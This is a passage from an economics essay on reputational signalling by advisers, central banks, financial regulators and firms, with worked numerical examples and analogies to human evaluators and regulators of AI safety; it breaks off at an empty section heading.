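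Advisers may also worry about seeming incompetent. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, study an expert of uncertain ability who recommends a safe option or a risky one. Only the risky option, if carried out, visibly succeeds or fails. If a success would improve the expert's standing by 2 and a failure would reduce it by 2, she recommends the risk when she thinks it at least 50 per cent likely to succeed. A famous expert might gain only 1 from a success and lose 4 from a failure, so she would need to be 80 per cent sure. A bonus worth 3 for a success would lower that threshold to 50 per cent. Famous experts are more cautious in this model because it assumes that failure hurts more, relative to success, as reputation rises. An expert who takes a risk and succeeds always gains standing, whereas Morris's adviser loses it by recommending action even when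 she is right.

### The mechanic nobody hires

Morris's adviser is always consulted in the second round. The damage can be much greater if clients can leave. Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, describe an expert whose wish to look good destroys all the value of the service for both the expert and the clients.

The expert is a car mechanic who serves one motorist after another. Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Later motorists see which repairs the mechanic made but not whether they were needed. A good mechanic wants what the customer wants, while a bad one always replaces the engine.

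Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the motorist, the wrong one leaves the motorist 2 worse off, and one mechanic in ten is bad. A good mechanic who always makes the right repair replaces half the engines, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. The odds start at 1 to 9 and reach 16 to 9 after four replacements in a row. Motorists stay away once the odds pass 2 to 1, so a fifth replacement would end the business.

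If the fifth car really needs an engine, a good mechanic can fit one, gain 1 and never work again. Or he can do a useless tune-up, which loses him 2 but proves that he is not bad. If motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good, he prefers the tune-up as long as he values a payoff next period at more than three quarters of the same payoff now.

The chance that a good mechanic's first five cars all need new engines is only 1 in 32. But the fifth motorist can work out that, after four replacements, even a good mechanic would do a tune-up whatever her car needed. That would be the wrong repair half the time, so she stays away. The business now ends after four replacements, so a good mechanic would avoid replacing the fourth motorist's engine, and she stays away too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier motorist, so nobody ever hires the mechanic, even though nine in ten are good.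 Wolitzky notes that some equilibria include occasional work if we drop the assumption that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Even then, a good mechanic's average payoff falls towards zero as he becomes more patient.

*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) looks for the conditions behind this result. Customers must be free to stay away, and must learn nothing more about the expert when they do. Anything the expert could do to make them want to come must carry some risk of making the expert look like a bad type. The expert must also be able to reduce that risk by serving customers worse, as the mechanic does with needless tune-ups.

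The problem remains even if later motorists also learn whether each car ran after the repair, as long as cars sometimes fail after a correct diagnosis and run after a wrong one. It disappears if customers can observe exactly how the mechanic behaves in every situation. The mechanic can also signal that he is not the bad type by giving customers money, but only if the gift is large enough that they would come even for a tune-up they might not need.

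Incorruptible mechanics, who make the right repair regardless of their reputation, help only if there are many of them. With the payoffs above, motorists will always come if more than a third of mechanics are incorruptible. But Wolitzky explains that when bad and incorruptible mechanics are both rare, the incorruptible ones must vastly outnumber the bad ones to prevent the collapse.

The losses also arise partly because each motorist hires the mechanic only once and has no reason to take a chance for the sake of what later customers might learn. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses are avoidable when all parties have long-run objectives. But a lasting relationship does not fully solve the problem. In *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting*, Deb, Mitchell and Pai (2022) model a principal who repeatedly decides whether to rely on an expert of unknown quality, while the expert wants to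 keep the job as long as possible. They find that the pressure to protect a reputation can be extremely strong unless both sides settle into very inefficient behaviour.

### Evaluators who fear the wrong label

By analogy, both results apply to an outside evaluator whom a regulator asks whether an AI system is safe to release, though neither was about the safety of new technology. Suppose the regulator suspects that some evaluators favour the industry and will pass any system. A finding of "safe" then harms the evaluator's reputation, as a recommendation to act does in Morris's model. With the same numbers as before, her reputation would fall from 0.5 to 0.43 even if the system she passed later proved safe. An honest evaluator who expects many more important cases later in her career therefore has a reason to overstate the danger of a minor system. A regulator anxious not to look captured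 by the industry may distort its own rules for similar reasons.

If the regulator mainly suspects evaluators of alarmism, a finding of "dangerous" looks suspicious, so an honest evaluator has a reason to understate the risk she found. She has a reason to exaggerate it if the regulator mainly suspects leniency. The same evaluator with the same evidence might therefore exaggerate the risk under one government and understate it under the next. If the regulator fears both biases equally and asks for a rating on a five-point scale, honest evaluators may avoid both ends of the scale.

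A regulator that understands these incentives will allow for them, so it need not be too strict or too lax on average. But it will have more trouble telling a real alarm from one that an evaluator raised to protect her name. A regulator that took reports at face value, which the models rule out, would make systematic errors as well.

An evaluator who happened to receive a run of safe systems would face the mechanic's problem. After enough clean reports, one more might lose her all future work, so she would be tempted to report a fault that wasn't there. Ely and colleagues discuss a similar temptation for a stockbroker, who may falsely forecast bad times so as not to resemble brokers who always forecast good ones. The analogy with the mechanic is weaker for the evaluator, because a regulator usually stays involved longer than a motorist who needs one repair, and can keep an evaluator on to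 learn more about her. A persuasive false case may also cost more to assemble than an honest report, and if it does, Ely and colleagues' result no longer applies.

Morris's assumptions also suggest what a regulator could change. If evaluators had to hand over test records that others could reproduce, the regulator could judge them on their evidence instead of their conclusions. Where the evidence depends on expert judgement that nobody can reproduce, the regulator could offer a fixed-term contract that no finding can shorten or extend. This would remove much of an honest evaluator's reason to distort her report, but the regulator would have to keep a biased evaluator until the contract ended.

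## How does a regulator show what it wants?

Unlike an adviser, who can only talk, a regulator can signal its motives through its early decisions. These can work as costly signals because they have drawbacks for the regulator, and the size of those drawbacks may depend on its motives. Economists first developed this idea for central banks, which can keep inflation low with little harm to the economy only if people expect them to. Later models deal with regulators that may favour the industry they oversee, and with bank supervisors whose decisions several groups watch at once.

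### A strict policymaker's first year

In the model of monetary policy that Robert Barro and David Gordon proposed in 1983, people sign wage contracts before the policymaker decides how much inflation to allow. If inflation is higher than they expected, unemployment falls for a time, so the policymaker is tempted to create surprise inflation. People know this and expect inflation from the start, so on average inflation is higher but unemployment is no lower.

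Vickers (1986), in *Signalling in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*, added doubt about the policymaker's preferences. A "dry" policymaker cares more about low inflation than about low unemployment, a "wet" one has the opposite priorities, and the public does not know which is in office. Salsano (2005), in *Monetary Policy in the Presence of Imperfect Observability of the Objectives*, sets out a payoff function of the kind Vickers used. In each period the policymaker receives

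c(π − πᵉ) − π²/2,

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and c is the weight on surprise inflation. Let c be 1 for a dry policymaker and 2 for a wet one, and suppose that each serves for two years and values them equally.

In the second year the policymaker has no later reputation to protect, so a dry one sets inflation at 1 per cent and a wet one at 2 per cent, the rates that maximise their payoffs whatever people expect. People therefore expect 1 per cent if they think the policymaker is dry and 2 per cent if they think it is wet. Looking dry lowers expected inflation by one point, which raises a dry policymaker's payoff by 1 and a wet one's by 2. The wet policymaker gains more from looking dry because it benefits more when inflation is higher than people expected.

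In the first year, a policymaker that prefers inflation of c but sets π loses (c − π)²/2. A wet policymaker, which prefers 2 per cent, gains 2 if it passes for a dry one, which prefers 1 per cent. The dry policymaker must set zero inflation to prove that it is dry, because the wet one's loss from copying it does not reach 2 until inflation is zero. That loss would be only 0.5 at 1 per cent and 1.125 at 0.5 per cent. The dry policymaker is willing to set zero because it loses 0.5 and gains 1. The wet policymaker does not imitate it and sets 2 per cent in the first year.

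The proof also harms the country. If people initially consider the two types equally likely, they expect inflation of 1 per cent in the first year, the average of zero and 2. A dry policymaker then delivers zero, which is less than the wage contracts allowed for, and unemployment rises. Vickers concludes that a period of high unemployment and unexpectedly low inflation may follow the election of a dry policymaker. Anyone judging the policymaker's aims by that first year alone would think it stricter than it is, because it would have chosen 1 per cent if people had known its preferences.

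The types could also pool, but the intuitive criterion rules this out. Suppose both set inflation at 1 per cent in the first year. Neither wants to deviate if people would take any other rate as a sign of a wet policymaker. However, a dry policymaker that set 0.2 per cent would lose 0.32 but gain 0.5 if people recognised it as dry. A wet policymaker that did the same would be worse off even if it fooled everyone, because it would give up a further 1.12 to gain 1. People who saw 0.2 per cent should therefore conclude that the policymaker is dry.

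### Is secrecy about motives useful?

Some economists took Vickers's result as an argument for secretive central banks. If the public is unsure of a policymaker's preferences, a dry policymaker has to hold inflation lower than it otherwise would, and expected inflation falls too. D'Amato and Pistoresi, in *La Riservatezza del Banchiere Centrale è un Bene o un Male?*, quote Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini's conclusion that incomplete information reduces the policymaker's losses "on average".

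Secrecy affects the two types differently. In the numerical case, the first-year payoff would be −0.5 for a dry policymaker and −2 for a wet one if people knew which they had. With even odds and secrecy, the dry policymaker gets −1 and the wet one gets 0. The average rises from −1.25 to −0.5, but only the wet policymaker gains, because it gets a surprise boom. The dry policymaker gains from secrecy only if people start out at least 75 per cent sure that it is dry, because expected inflation is then low enough for zero inflation to do little damage.

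D'Amato and Pistoresi reach a similar conclusion in a version of the model with a continuous range of policymaker types. Uncertainty about the policymaker is useful when people expect low inflation, but harmful when they expect high inflation, because proving strictness then requires a deep recession. A new government that faces high expected inflation may do better to show its intentions before it sets policy. It could tie the currency to a stronger one, hand monetary policy to a central banker with an established reputation, or negotiate wages to fit an inflation target.

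A safety regulator that takes over after years of lax enforcement could prove that it is strict by punishing the first few firms harder than it thinks right, but those firms would have planned for the old standard. Publishing a binding schedule of penalties might convince firms just as well and do less harm, provided the regulator could not depart from it.

### When the lenient imitate the strict

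Backus and Driffill had applied Kreps and Wilson's chain-store analysis to the same problem in *Inflation and Reputation* (1984), two years before Vickers, and reached nearly the opposite result. In their account, a policymaker that wants to inflate keeps inflation low for a while so that people mistake it for one that never inflates. In Robert Barro's *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information* (1986), the uncommitted policymaker masquerades as the committed one.

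The earlier numbers can be adapted to this version by replacing the dry policymaker with a committed one that always sets zero inflation. A wet policymaker still loses 2 by setting zero in the first year. If people then think it is committed with probability μ, they expect inflation of 2(1 − μ) in the second year, so the wet policymaker gains 4μ from the surprise. Imitation is worthwhile if μ is at least one half.

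If people initially think there is at least a 50 per cent chance that the policymaker is not wet, every wet policymaker sets zero inflation in the first year and 2 per cent in the second. If they start at 20 per cent, only a quarter of wet policymakers do this in equilibrium, as in the pledge game with the same prior, and zero first-year inflation raises the belief to 50 per cent.

The imitation makes it harder for a committed policymaker to convince the public. In the 20 per cent case, people expect inflation of 1.2 per cent in the first year and, having seen zero, still expect 1 per cent in the second. The committed policymaker delivers zero inflation in both years and causes unemployment each time, whereas Vickers's dry policymaker has convinced everyone after one year. Backus and Driffill offered this as an explanation of why attempts to reduce inflation can cause recession even when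 prices adjust freely. Their *Rational Expectations and Policy Credibility Following a Change in Regime* (1985) describes how the public and the government learn about each other after such a change of policy.

Uncommitted policymakers imitate committed ones for longer when the term of office is longer. Rogoff (1986), in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, explains that in Barro's version no policymaker inflates in the early years of a sufficiently long term. Later, uncommitted policymakers begin to inflate with some probability each year, and expected inflation jumps. It then stays roughly constant as long as nobody sees any inflation, because two effects cancel out. An uncommitted policymaker is more likely to inflate as the end of the term approaches, but each year without inflation makes it more likely that the policymaker is committed.

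Rogoff traces the disagreement between Backus and Driffill and Vickers to a seemingly minor difference in how they model a tough policymaker. Backus and Driffill's is in effect a "robot" programmed never to inflate. It cannot choose an even lower inflation rate to distinguish itself, so a wet policymaker can always match it. Vickers's dry policymaker merely dislikes inflation more than most people do, and can cut it further than a wet one would tolerate. D'Amato and Pistoresi describe the result as a reversal, since the possible presence of tough types restrains weak ones in Backus and Driffill's model, whereas in Vickers's the possible presence of weak types forces tough ones to be stricter than they would like.

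Driffill's *Macroeconomic Policy Games with Incomplete Information* reconciled the two results by allowing a broader range of preferences. D'Amato and Pistoresi describe the outcome as partly pooling and partly separating, and Salsano's model has the same structure. The toughest policymakers all set zero inflation, because distinguishing themselves from one another would cause too much unemployment. Wetter ones each choose a different positive rate, and the wettest makes no effort to look tougher than it is. Zero inflation therefore shows that a policymaker belongs to the tough group, but not how tough it is. In Salsano's model, some people also know the policymaker's preferences from the start, and as their share grows, the outcome moves towards full separation.

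Driffill also added random shocks, so the government cannot control the economy exactly and the public cannot see exactly what the government did. He tentatively found that the shocks greatly weaken the restraint that reputation imposes, for much the same reason that noisy information protects a dishonest adviser. According to Rogoff, Alex Cukierman and Allan Meltzer argued in 1986 that a central bank has reason to adopt imprecise methods of control because they mask its intentions.

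Rogoff objects mainly that these models' predictions depend on what the public believes at the outset, and that nobody has explained where those beliefs come from. He also doubts the assumption that a policymaker does as it likes in its final year because it has nothing left to protect. A policymaker that cares about the country after it leaves office should consider what people will infer about its successor, since governments do not choose successors at random. He adds that tough policymakers can prove themselves in other ways, such as by running a smaller budget deficit or appointing conservative central bankers.

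In enforcement, an agency whose statute fixes a single penalty is in the same position as the robot. A strict agency cannot exceed that penalty, so a lenient one can imitate it for as long as that benefits it. If the strict agency had discretion over penalties, it could start with one so severe that a lenient agency would not copy it, and relax later. *First Impressions Matter* (Hansen and McMahon, 2016) reports that members of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee similarly vote for tougher policy when they are new.

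### A benevolent regulator and the fine print

Outsiders can often observe how strict a regulator is, though imperfectly. Its loyalty to the public is harder to see, partly because regulation is complicated. *A Theory of Regulatory Fine Print* (Ganuza and Ruiz-Verdú, 2023) gives two examples. Voters may know the minimum ratio of capital to risky assets that banks must hold, but not which assets count as capital or how the rules weigh each risk. They may know the fuel economy carmakers must achieve, but not the easier targets for heavier vehicles or the bonuses for cars that can run on other fuels.

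In one model, a regulator sets a payment to a firm and the quality standard the firm must meet. Voters see the payment but not the standard, and the standard's effects appear too late to influence their judgement. The regulator can serve two terms, and voters decide after the first whether to keep it. A benevolent regulator cares about the public and about staying in office, while a captured one also values the firm's profits.

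Suppose, for example, that a standard of level q is worth 4q − q²/2 to the public and costs the firm q²/2, and that the firm will stop operating if it makes a loss. The public's benefit minus the firm's cost is greatest at a standard of 2, and both regulators would choose that level if reputation did not matter. The benevolent regulator would pay the firm 2, just enough to cover its costs, leaving the public with a net benefit of 4. The captured regulator would pay 3, giving the firm a profit of 1 and leaving the public with 3. If the captured regulator counts each unit of profit twice, up to a profit of 1, its payoff is 3 + 2 = 5.

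Voters would like to keep the benevolent regulator, so each type wants to look benevolent. Suppose that reputation is worth 2 to either type. If the benevolent regulator paid 2, the captured regulator would copy it, because it could lower the hidden standard to about 1.4 and restore the firm's profit. It would lose only about 0.34 by imitating, which is less than the reputation is worth.

To stand out, the benevolent regulator must reduce the payment to 0.5, the point at which the captured regulator would lose 2 by imitating it. The firm can then afford a standard of only 1, so the benevolent regulator must lower the standard in the fine print to keep the firm in business. The public's net benefit falls from 4 to 3, but the benevolent regulator accepts this loss of 1 because it gains 2. The captured regulator does not imitate it, and instead pays the firm 3 and sets the standard at its efficient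 level.

Voters who compared the two payments would correctly identify the benevolent regulator, but in this case the public gets 3 from either regulator in the first term. The public benefits from identifying the benevolent one in the second term, when that regulator no longer has to prove its motives and the public gets 4. The waste involved in proving them resembles the needless tune-ups of Ely and Välimäki's mechanic, and Ganuza and Ruiz-Verdú use the same name for it, "bad reputation".

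Signalling does not always harm the public. A benevolent regulator that cares only about voters already leaves the firm no spare profit, so the public bears the whole loss from a lower standard. A regulator with a little sympathy for the firm would leave it some profit without signalling. If that regulator cuts the payment to distinguish itself from a more heavily captured one, part of the cut comes out of the firm's profit, and the public may end up better off.

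In the model, reforms that increase accountability make it harder for a benevolent regulator to distinguish itself. They give voters' opinion of the regulator more influence on whether it stays in office. A captured regulator then gains more from imitating a benevolent one, which must cut the payment further to stand out. If the value of looking benevolent rose from 2 to 2.5 in the numerical case, the payment would have to fall to 0.3 and the standard to about 0.77. The public would then get 2.5 in the first term, less than a captured regulator would have given it.

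The distortion also gives voters less reason to dismiss a bad regulator. Suppose voters know that the incumbent is captured, and a replacement has an even chance of being benevolent. Without signalling, the replacement would bring the public 3.5 on average in its first term, against 3 from the incumbent. With signalling as in the original case, even a benevolent replacement would bring only 3, so voters who look one term ahead gain nothing from the change. Greater accountability would otherwise reduce a captured regulator's chance of re-election, but Ganuza and Ruiz-Verdú find that this effect can offset part or even all of that reduction.

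Transparency has mixed effects too. Ganuza and Ruiz-Verdú compare a regime in which voters see one of three terms with one in which they see two. When voters see two, a benevolent regulator can signal through whichever causes less waste. Imitating it also becomes less attractive to a captured regulator, which has only one hidden term left for compensating the firm, so a smaller sacrifice is enough to deter imitation. But a benevolent regulator that still needs to compensate the firm must also do so through that one term, which is less efficient than spreading the adjustment over two. And where signalling was helping the public, the smaller sacrifice reduces that benefit.

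If the same incentives applied to AI, a regulator anxious to look independent might announce that every large system must pass a safety test, then set a low pass mark. In this model, the regulator that weakens the hidden terms is the benevolent one, and it does so only because the visible terms are so harsh. A critic who saw the low pass mark as evidence of capture might therefore be wrong.

### One rescue, two audiences

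So far each regulator has had one audience and wanted it to believe one thing. Bank supervisors often have two audiences. In *Information Management in Banking Crises*, Shapiro and Skeie (2013) study a regulator that deals with two troubled banks in succession. Depositors at the second bank will withdraw their money if they fear that nobody would rescue it, but its owners may gamble if they are confident of a rescue.

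The regulator's hidden trait is how difficult it is for it to put public money into a bank. A regulator with easy access to funds would rather rescue a weak bank than risk its failure. One that faces a deadlocked parliament or an indebted treasury would rather leave the bank open and say nothing, hoping that depositors will not realise the bank is weak. This practice is known as forbearance. Both regulators want the best outcome for the economy and differ only in how difficult a rescue is for them.

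Suppose that half of all banks are sound, and that depositors at the second bank will withdraw unless they think it at least 60 per cent likely to be sound. The regulator leaves sound banks alone and puts capital into weak ones unless it is short of funds. If depositors think there is an even chance that it is short of funds, they expect it to leave alone 75 banks out of 100, made up of the 50 sound ones and 25 weak ones. A bank that gets no help is then 67 per cent likely to be sound, and depositors stay. If they put the chance that the regulator is short of funds at 80 per cent, the figure falls to 56 per cent and they run. The regulator would then have to put some capital even into sound banks to prove they were sound.

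Suppose the owners of a weak bank can keep 45 if business goes well, or 75 if they also take a gamble that makes the losses worse when business goes badly. A regulator with easy funding would rescue the bank whether or not it had gambled. A regulator short of funds could not afford to rescue a bank that had gambled, and would close it. The gamble is therefore worth taking only if the owners think there is less than a 40 per cent chance that the regulator is short of funds.

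With these numbers, the regulator does best if its reputation for being short of funds stays between 40 and 67 per cent, because owners are then cautious and depositors are calm. A reputation at either extreme would make owners less cautious or depositors less calm, so either type of regulator may have reason to hide whether it is short of funds.

How a regulator handles the first weak bank affects its reputation. Shapiro and Skeie find several equilibria when depositors start out confident enough about banks in general. In one, each type of regulator does what it prefers, and a rescue reveals that the regulator has easy access to funds. In another, the regulator with easy access to funds does not rescue the first bank, although it would prefer to, so that the second bank cannot count on help. In a third, the regulator short of funds pays for a rescue it can hardly afford, to reassure depositors.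 The equilibrium that the parties expect therefore determines which type of regulator, if either, acts against its preference.

Shapiro and Skeie connect the tough outcome with the American government's decision not to save the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008, and with German leaders' tough talk about rescues in 2010 and 2011. They connect the reassuring outcome with Ireland, which guaranteed its banks even though they were too large for the state to support. They concede that the effect of reputation is hard to isolate in these episodes. Both outcomes are equilibria that depend on how outsiders would interpret unexpected conduct. For both, Shapiro and Skeie's conditions assume that if a regulator acts unexpectedly, the second bank will conclude that the regulator probably has easy funding. That belief fits the tough outcome better than the reassuring one, in which the regulator is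 supposed to worry about looking short of money.

A regulator can also publish verifiable evidence about the banks, such as the results of stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe downturn. In Shapiro and Skeie's model, a regulator short of funds avoids informative tests while depositors are optimistic, because the tests would expose the weak banks it prefers to hide. When depositors are pessimistic, it has to test to save the sound banks from a run. In the only equilibrium with testing, both types of regulator test, so depositors learn about the banks from the results but can't infer the regulator's type from its decision to test.

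### Soft tests and tough tests

A regulator can signal its motives through stress test results. *Stress Testing and Bank Lending* (Shapiro and Zeng, 2019) models a regulator that tests the same bank twice and requires it to raise more capital if it fails. The regulator may be "lenient" and pass every bank, or "strategic" and weigh the cost of lost lending against the cost of a default. The bank does not know which type it faces, so it uses the first result to decide whether to make a risky loan before the second test.

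From the public's point of view, a bank may take too much risk, because its owners do not bear all the losses, or too little, because raising capital would dilute their stake. A strategic regulator that fears too little lending passes a bank that ought to fail, to look lenient. One that fears reckless lending fails a bank that ought to pass, to show that it is not lenient. Shapiro and Zeng compare the lenient outcome with the European Union's 2016 stress test, which dropped the pass-fail distinction and found only one bank short of capital, and the tough outcome with American tests, which critics have often called too severe. In another equilibrium, the regulator simply reports what it finds.

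More than one of these outcomes can be possible under identical conditions, because expectations reinforce themselves. Suppose the bank initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the regulator is lenient. A pass raises that probability to only 56 per cent if the bank expects a strategic regulator to pass it 80 per cent of the time, but to 83 per cent if it expects a strategic regulator to pass it just 20 per cent of the time. In the second case, the bank feels free to take more risk after a pass, so a strategic regulator has more reason to avoid giving one, which confirms the bank's expectation. Two countries with similar banks and regulators could therefore settle into very different testing regimes, and neither regime would be good evidence of what its regulator values.

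Shapiro and Zeng also find that a regulator may delay a test or run an uninformative one, which is an extreme form of softness. Tests are less informative when capital is hard to raise. A bank that failed the test would then probably be unable to raise the money anyway, so a false result does less immediate damage and the regulator loses less from it. Tests are more accurate for banks whose collapse would damage the rest of the system, because mistakes about them do more harm. A regulator that could commit in advance to a fixed use of the results, for example by announcing the test scenarios early, could help the parties settle on one equilibrium.

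### Doubts about competence

A regulator may also distort its decisions when nobody questions its motives. In *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance* (Morrison and White, 2013), depositors rely on the regulator to keep unsound banks out of the market, but they are unsure how well it can identify them. When the regulator closes a bank, it admits that it approved an unsound one. Depositors then lose confidence in other banks it approved, even if those banks have no dealings with the failed one and hold quite different assets.

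Suppose a competent regulator approves 5 unsound banks in every 100, an incompetent one approves 30, and depositors consider the two types of regulator equally likely. They then expect 17.5 per cent of approved banks to be unsound. If the first bank they learn about is unsound, the probability that the regulator is competent falls to 14 per cent, and they expect about 26 per cent of its other banks to be unsound. Depositors who would tolerate a risk of 20 per cent now withdraw their money from those other banks, although nothing about the banks has changed.

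Morrison and White argue that depositors leave too early from society's point of view, because banks create benefits that depositors do not receive. A regulator that wants the best for the public may therefore secretly keep a failing bank open. This forbearance is worthwhile only when the regulator's reputation is middling, since the other banks will survive an admitted mistake if its reputation is excellent, and if its reputation is very poor, it screens so badly that the banking system is not worth preserving.

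During the financial crisis in Britain, depositors ran on Northern Rock after the Bank of England publicly announced emergency support, whereas HBOS and RBS received secret loans and suffered no such run. The comparison suggests that secrecy may have helped prevent runs, but the three banks differed in other ways, and Northern Rock's troubles came first.

Secrecy makes depositors less willing to trust banks, because they know that the regulator may be hiding failures. Morrison and White conclude that a regulator with a weak reputation should have little discretion and should disclose all its lending decisions. One with a middling reputation should be free to act in secret, and for one with a strong reputation the choice makes no difference. The argument assumes that the regulator can be trusted to use secrecy for the public's benefit, an assumption that Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor had dropped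 in 1993. Morrison and White explain that in Boot and Thakor's model the regulator protects its reputation for the sake of its own career, and forbearance is never the best policy for the public.

A policy of secrecy therefore needs a regulator whose motives nobody doubts. Combining the two kinds of doubt would be harder, because an observer who discovered a hidden rescue could not tell whether the regulator was protecting depositors, its own career or the bank's owners.

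### Which regulator distorts its conduct?

The models disagree about which regulator departs from its preferred policy, and the disagreement follows from what is hidden and who is watching.

| Model | What is hidden | Who watches | Who distorts its conduct, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickers | Dislike of inflation | People who set wages | The dry policymaker sets inflation too low at first |
| Backus and Driffill | Commitment to zero inflation | People who set wages | The wet policymaker imitates the committed one |
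| Ganuza and Ruiz-Verdú | Sympathy for the firm | Voters | The benevolent regulator pays too little and lowers the hidden standard |
| Shapiro and Skeie | Cost of a rescue | Depositors and bank owners | Either type, depending on the equilibrium |
| Shapiro and Zeng | Whether the regulator passes every bank | The tested bank | The strategic regulator is too soft or too tough |
| Morrison and White | Skill at screening banks | Depositors | A regulator of middling reputation hides a failure |

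Part of the answer comes from the models' assumptions. Backus and Driffill's committed policymaker and Shapiro and Zeng's lenient regulator follow fixed rules, so only the other type can adjust its conduct. When both types act strategically and only one reputation is desirable, as in Vickers's model and in Ganuza and Ruiz-Verdú's, the type with the better reputation to gain acts more extremely than the other is willing to copy. Morris's well-meaning adviser also distorts what she says, but a biased adviser can imitate her words too easily for them to prove her motives.

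## What does a firm's early safety measure tell a regulator?

A firm that does more for safety than the law requires may have found a cheap way to do it, may care about the public, or may hope to make a new law unnecessary. A regulator that sees only the measure cannot tell these reasons apart, although each calls for a different response. If the measure is cheap, the regulator may want to require it of every firm. If the firm has good motives, the regulator can trust it in matters that are hard to check. If the firm wants to avoid a new law, it may drop the measure once the law is no longer likely.

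### A leader that wants a stricter rule

A firm that cares only about profit may voluntarily meet a costly standard to get the government to impose it on a rival. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò 2008) models two firms that know what a cleaner technology costs and a benevolent government that does not. One firm can use the technology more cheaply than the other. If that firm adopts the technology before the law requires it, the government learns that compliance is affordable and tightens the rules, which hurts the rival more.

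Suppose a regulator is considering requiring two AI developers, a leader and a rival, to adopt a safeguard. At each firm, the safeguard is worth 5 a year to the public. It costs the rival 6 a year and the leader either 2 or 6, and the regulator does not know which. If the leader's cost is 2, a mandate is worthwhile because it brings total benefits of 10 at a total cost of 8. If the leader's cost is 6, the total cost is 12, which exceeds the benefits. The regulator thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that the leader's cost is low, so without further evidence it does not impose the mandate.

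A mandate would force the rival to raise its prices, and some of its customers would move to the leader. Suppose this shifts 5 in profit from the rival to the leader, which doesn't affect the regulator's calculation. A low-cost leader that adopts the safeguard this year pays 2 now and 2 next year under the mandate, and gains 5 from its rival, for a net gain of 1. A high-cost leader would pay 6 each year for the same 5, a net loss of 7. Early adoption therefore proves that the leader's cost is low, and the regulator imposes the mandate.

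With these numbers, the leader could have shown that its cost was low by asking for a mandate, without adopting the measure early. A high-cost leader would never want a mandate that cost it 6 and brought in at most 5. Denicolò excludes this by assuming that the leader gains from regulation whatever its cost, which would be true here if either kind of leader took 7 from the rival. A high-cost leader would then gain 1 from a mandate and would ask for it too, so the request would be cheap talk. But it would not spend 6 on early adoption to gain 1, whereas a low-cost leader would spend 2 to gain 5.

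The signal becomes less reliable if the mandate lasts a long time. Over eight years, a high-cost leader would gain 8 from the mandate, more than the 6 it would spend to adopt early. The outcome is then partly pooling, as in the pledge game. A quarter of high-cost leaders adopt early, and the regulator responds to early adoption with a mandate three times out of four. In 100 such industries, 20 low-cost leaders and 20 high-cost ones adopt the safeguard, and the regulator imposes 30 mandates, half of which cost more than they are worth. Denicolò calls this "over-overcompliance". Because the regulator can't tell the two types of leader apart, it also fails to impose a worthwhile mandate in five industries.

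Denicolò calculates how much the future has to matter for a firm to signal or imitate. In one case, a high-cost leader's profit falls from 0.111 to 0.063 while it alone uses the clean technology, then rises to 0.141 once its rival must use it too. The leader will imitate a low-cost one only if the period after regulation counts at least 1.65 times as much as the period before. In another case, the stricter rule keeps a new competitor out of the market. A low-cost incumbent then signals if the later period counts at least 0.73 times as much as the first, and a high-cost one imitates it if the later period counts more than 3.71 times as much. Since laws often stay in force for many years, a regulator has reason to worry about imitation.

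Denicolò's main example is the oil company Arco. When California tightened its petrol standards in 1992, the industry association strongly opposed the change, but Arco, the largest firm, supported it. Arco had developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s and asked the state to base the new standards on it. The industry became more concentrated afterwards, which suggests Arco may have gained at its rivals' expense.

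The economist Thomas Lyon, writing in the magazine *Regulation* (2003), gives a similar account of DuPont, the largest producer of the CFC gases that damage the ozone layer. By the 1970s, DuPont's patents had expired and CFCs brought in little profit. In 1987 an international agreement, the Montreal Protocol, called for production to fall by half. The following year DuPont volunteered to end production by 1999 and accelerated its research into substitutes, where it already had a large lead. In 1990 governments agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, and DuPont gained more from it than any other firm.

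DuPont's offer may have shown governments that a phase-out was affordable, but they had other reasons to act. Strong new evidence of damage to the ozone layer had appeared in March 1988, just before the offer. The offer was also still only a promise, and DuPont's spending on substitutes was better evidence of what a phase-out would cost.

Lyon adds that such signals benefit society only if policymakers weigh everyone's interests fairly. A regulator that mainly wants to help one domestic firm could use the same evidence to justify a rule that shuts out competitors and does little for the environment.

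### Why a low-cost firm may hide what it can do

Without a rival, the same leader would want to hide its low cost. The safeguard is still worth 5 to the public, so a mandate on this single firm is worthwhile if the safeguard costs 2 and wasteful if it costs 6. But the firm no longer gains from a mandate. If it adopted the safeguard early, it would pay 2 this year and then be required to keep paying. So it does nothing, as a high-cost firm would, and the regulator learns nothing about its cost.

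A planner who sees a factory produce more than expected will raise its target, so the factory holds back to avoid harder targets later. This is the ratchet effect, which Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985) studied in centrally planned economies in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*. Tirole and Laffont (1988) examined the same problem over two periods, where a principal, such as a regulator, observes an agent's first-period cost or profit and then revises the terms. That result depends on both the agent's underlying cost and its effort, so an efficient agent can hide its ability by working less hard.

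A regulator could try to pay the firm to reveal its cost. If it offered a grant of 3 for a one-year trial of the safeguard, a low-cost firm would refuse, even though the trial would cost it only 2, because it would then face a mandate that cost it another 2 the next year. The firm would need a grant of at least 4, or at least 10 if the mandate lasted four years. But a high-cost firm might take a grant of 10 too, spend 6 on the trial, keep the remaining 4 and leave the market before the mandate began. Tirole and Laffont also allow the agent to quit after the first period, which makes it harder to buy information this way.

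The difficulty arises because the regulator cannot make a binding promise not to use what it learns from the trial. If it could, the firm would accept the grant of 3. But a benevolent regulator that learned a safeguard worth 5 cost only 2 would be tempted to break the promise for the public's sake, while a captured regulator would find it easier to keep.

When a low-cost leader has a rival, its behaviour depends on how much profit a one-year mandate would shift to it. If the amount is less than 2, the leader hides its low cost. If the amount is between 2 and 4, the leader would welcome a mandate but would not spend 2 to bring one about. It adopts the safeguard early only if the amount is above 4. A regulator should therefore be careful about treating inaction as evidence that a safeguard is expensive, especially where one firm dominates the market.

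### Heading off a law

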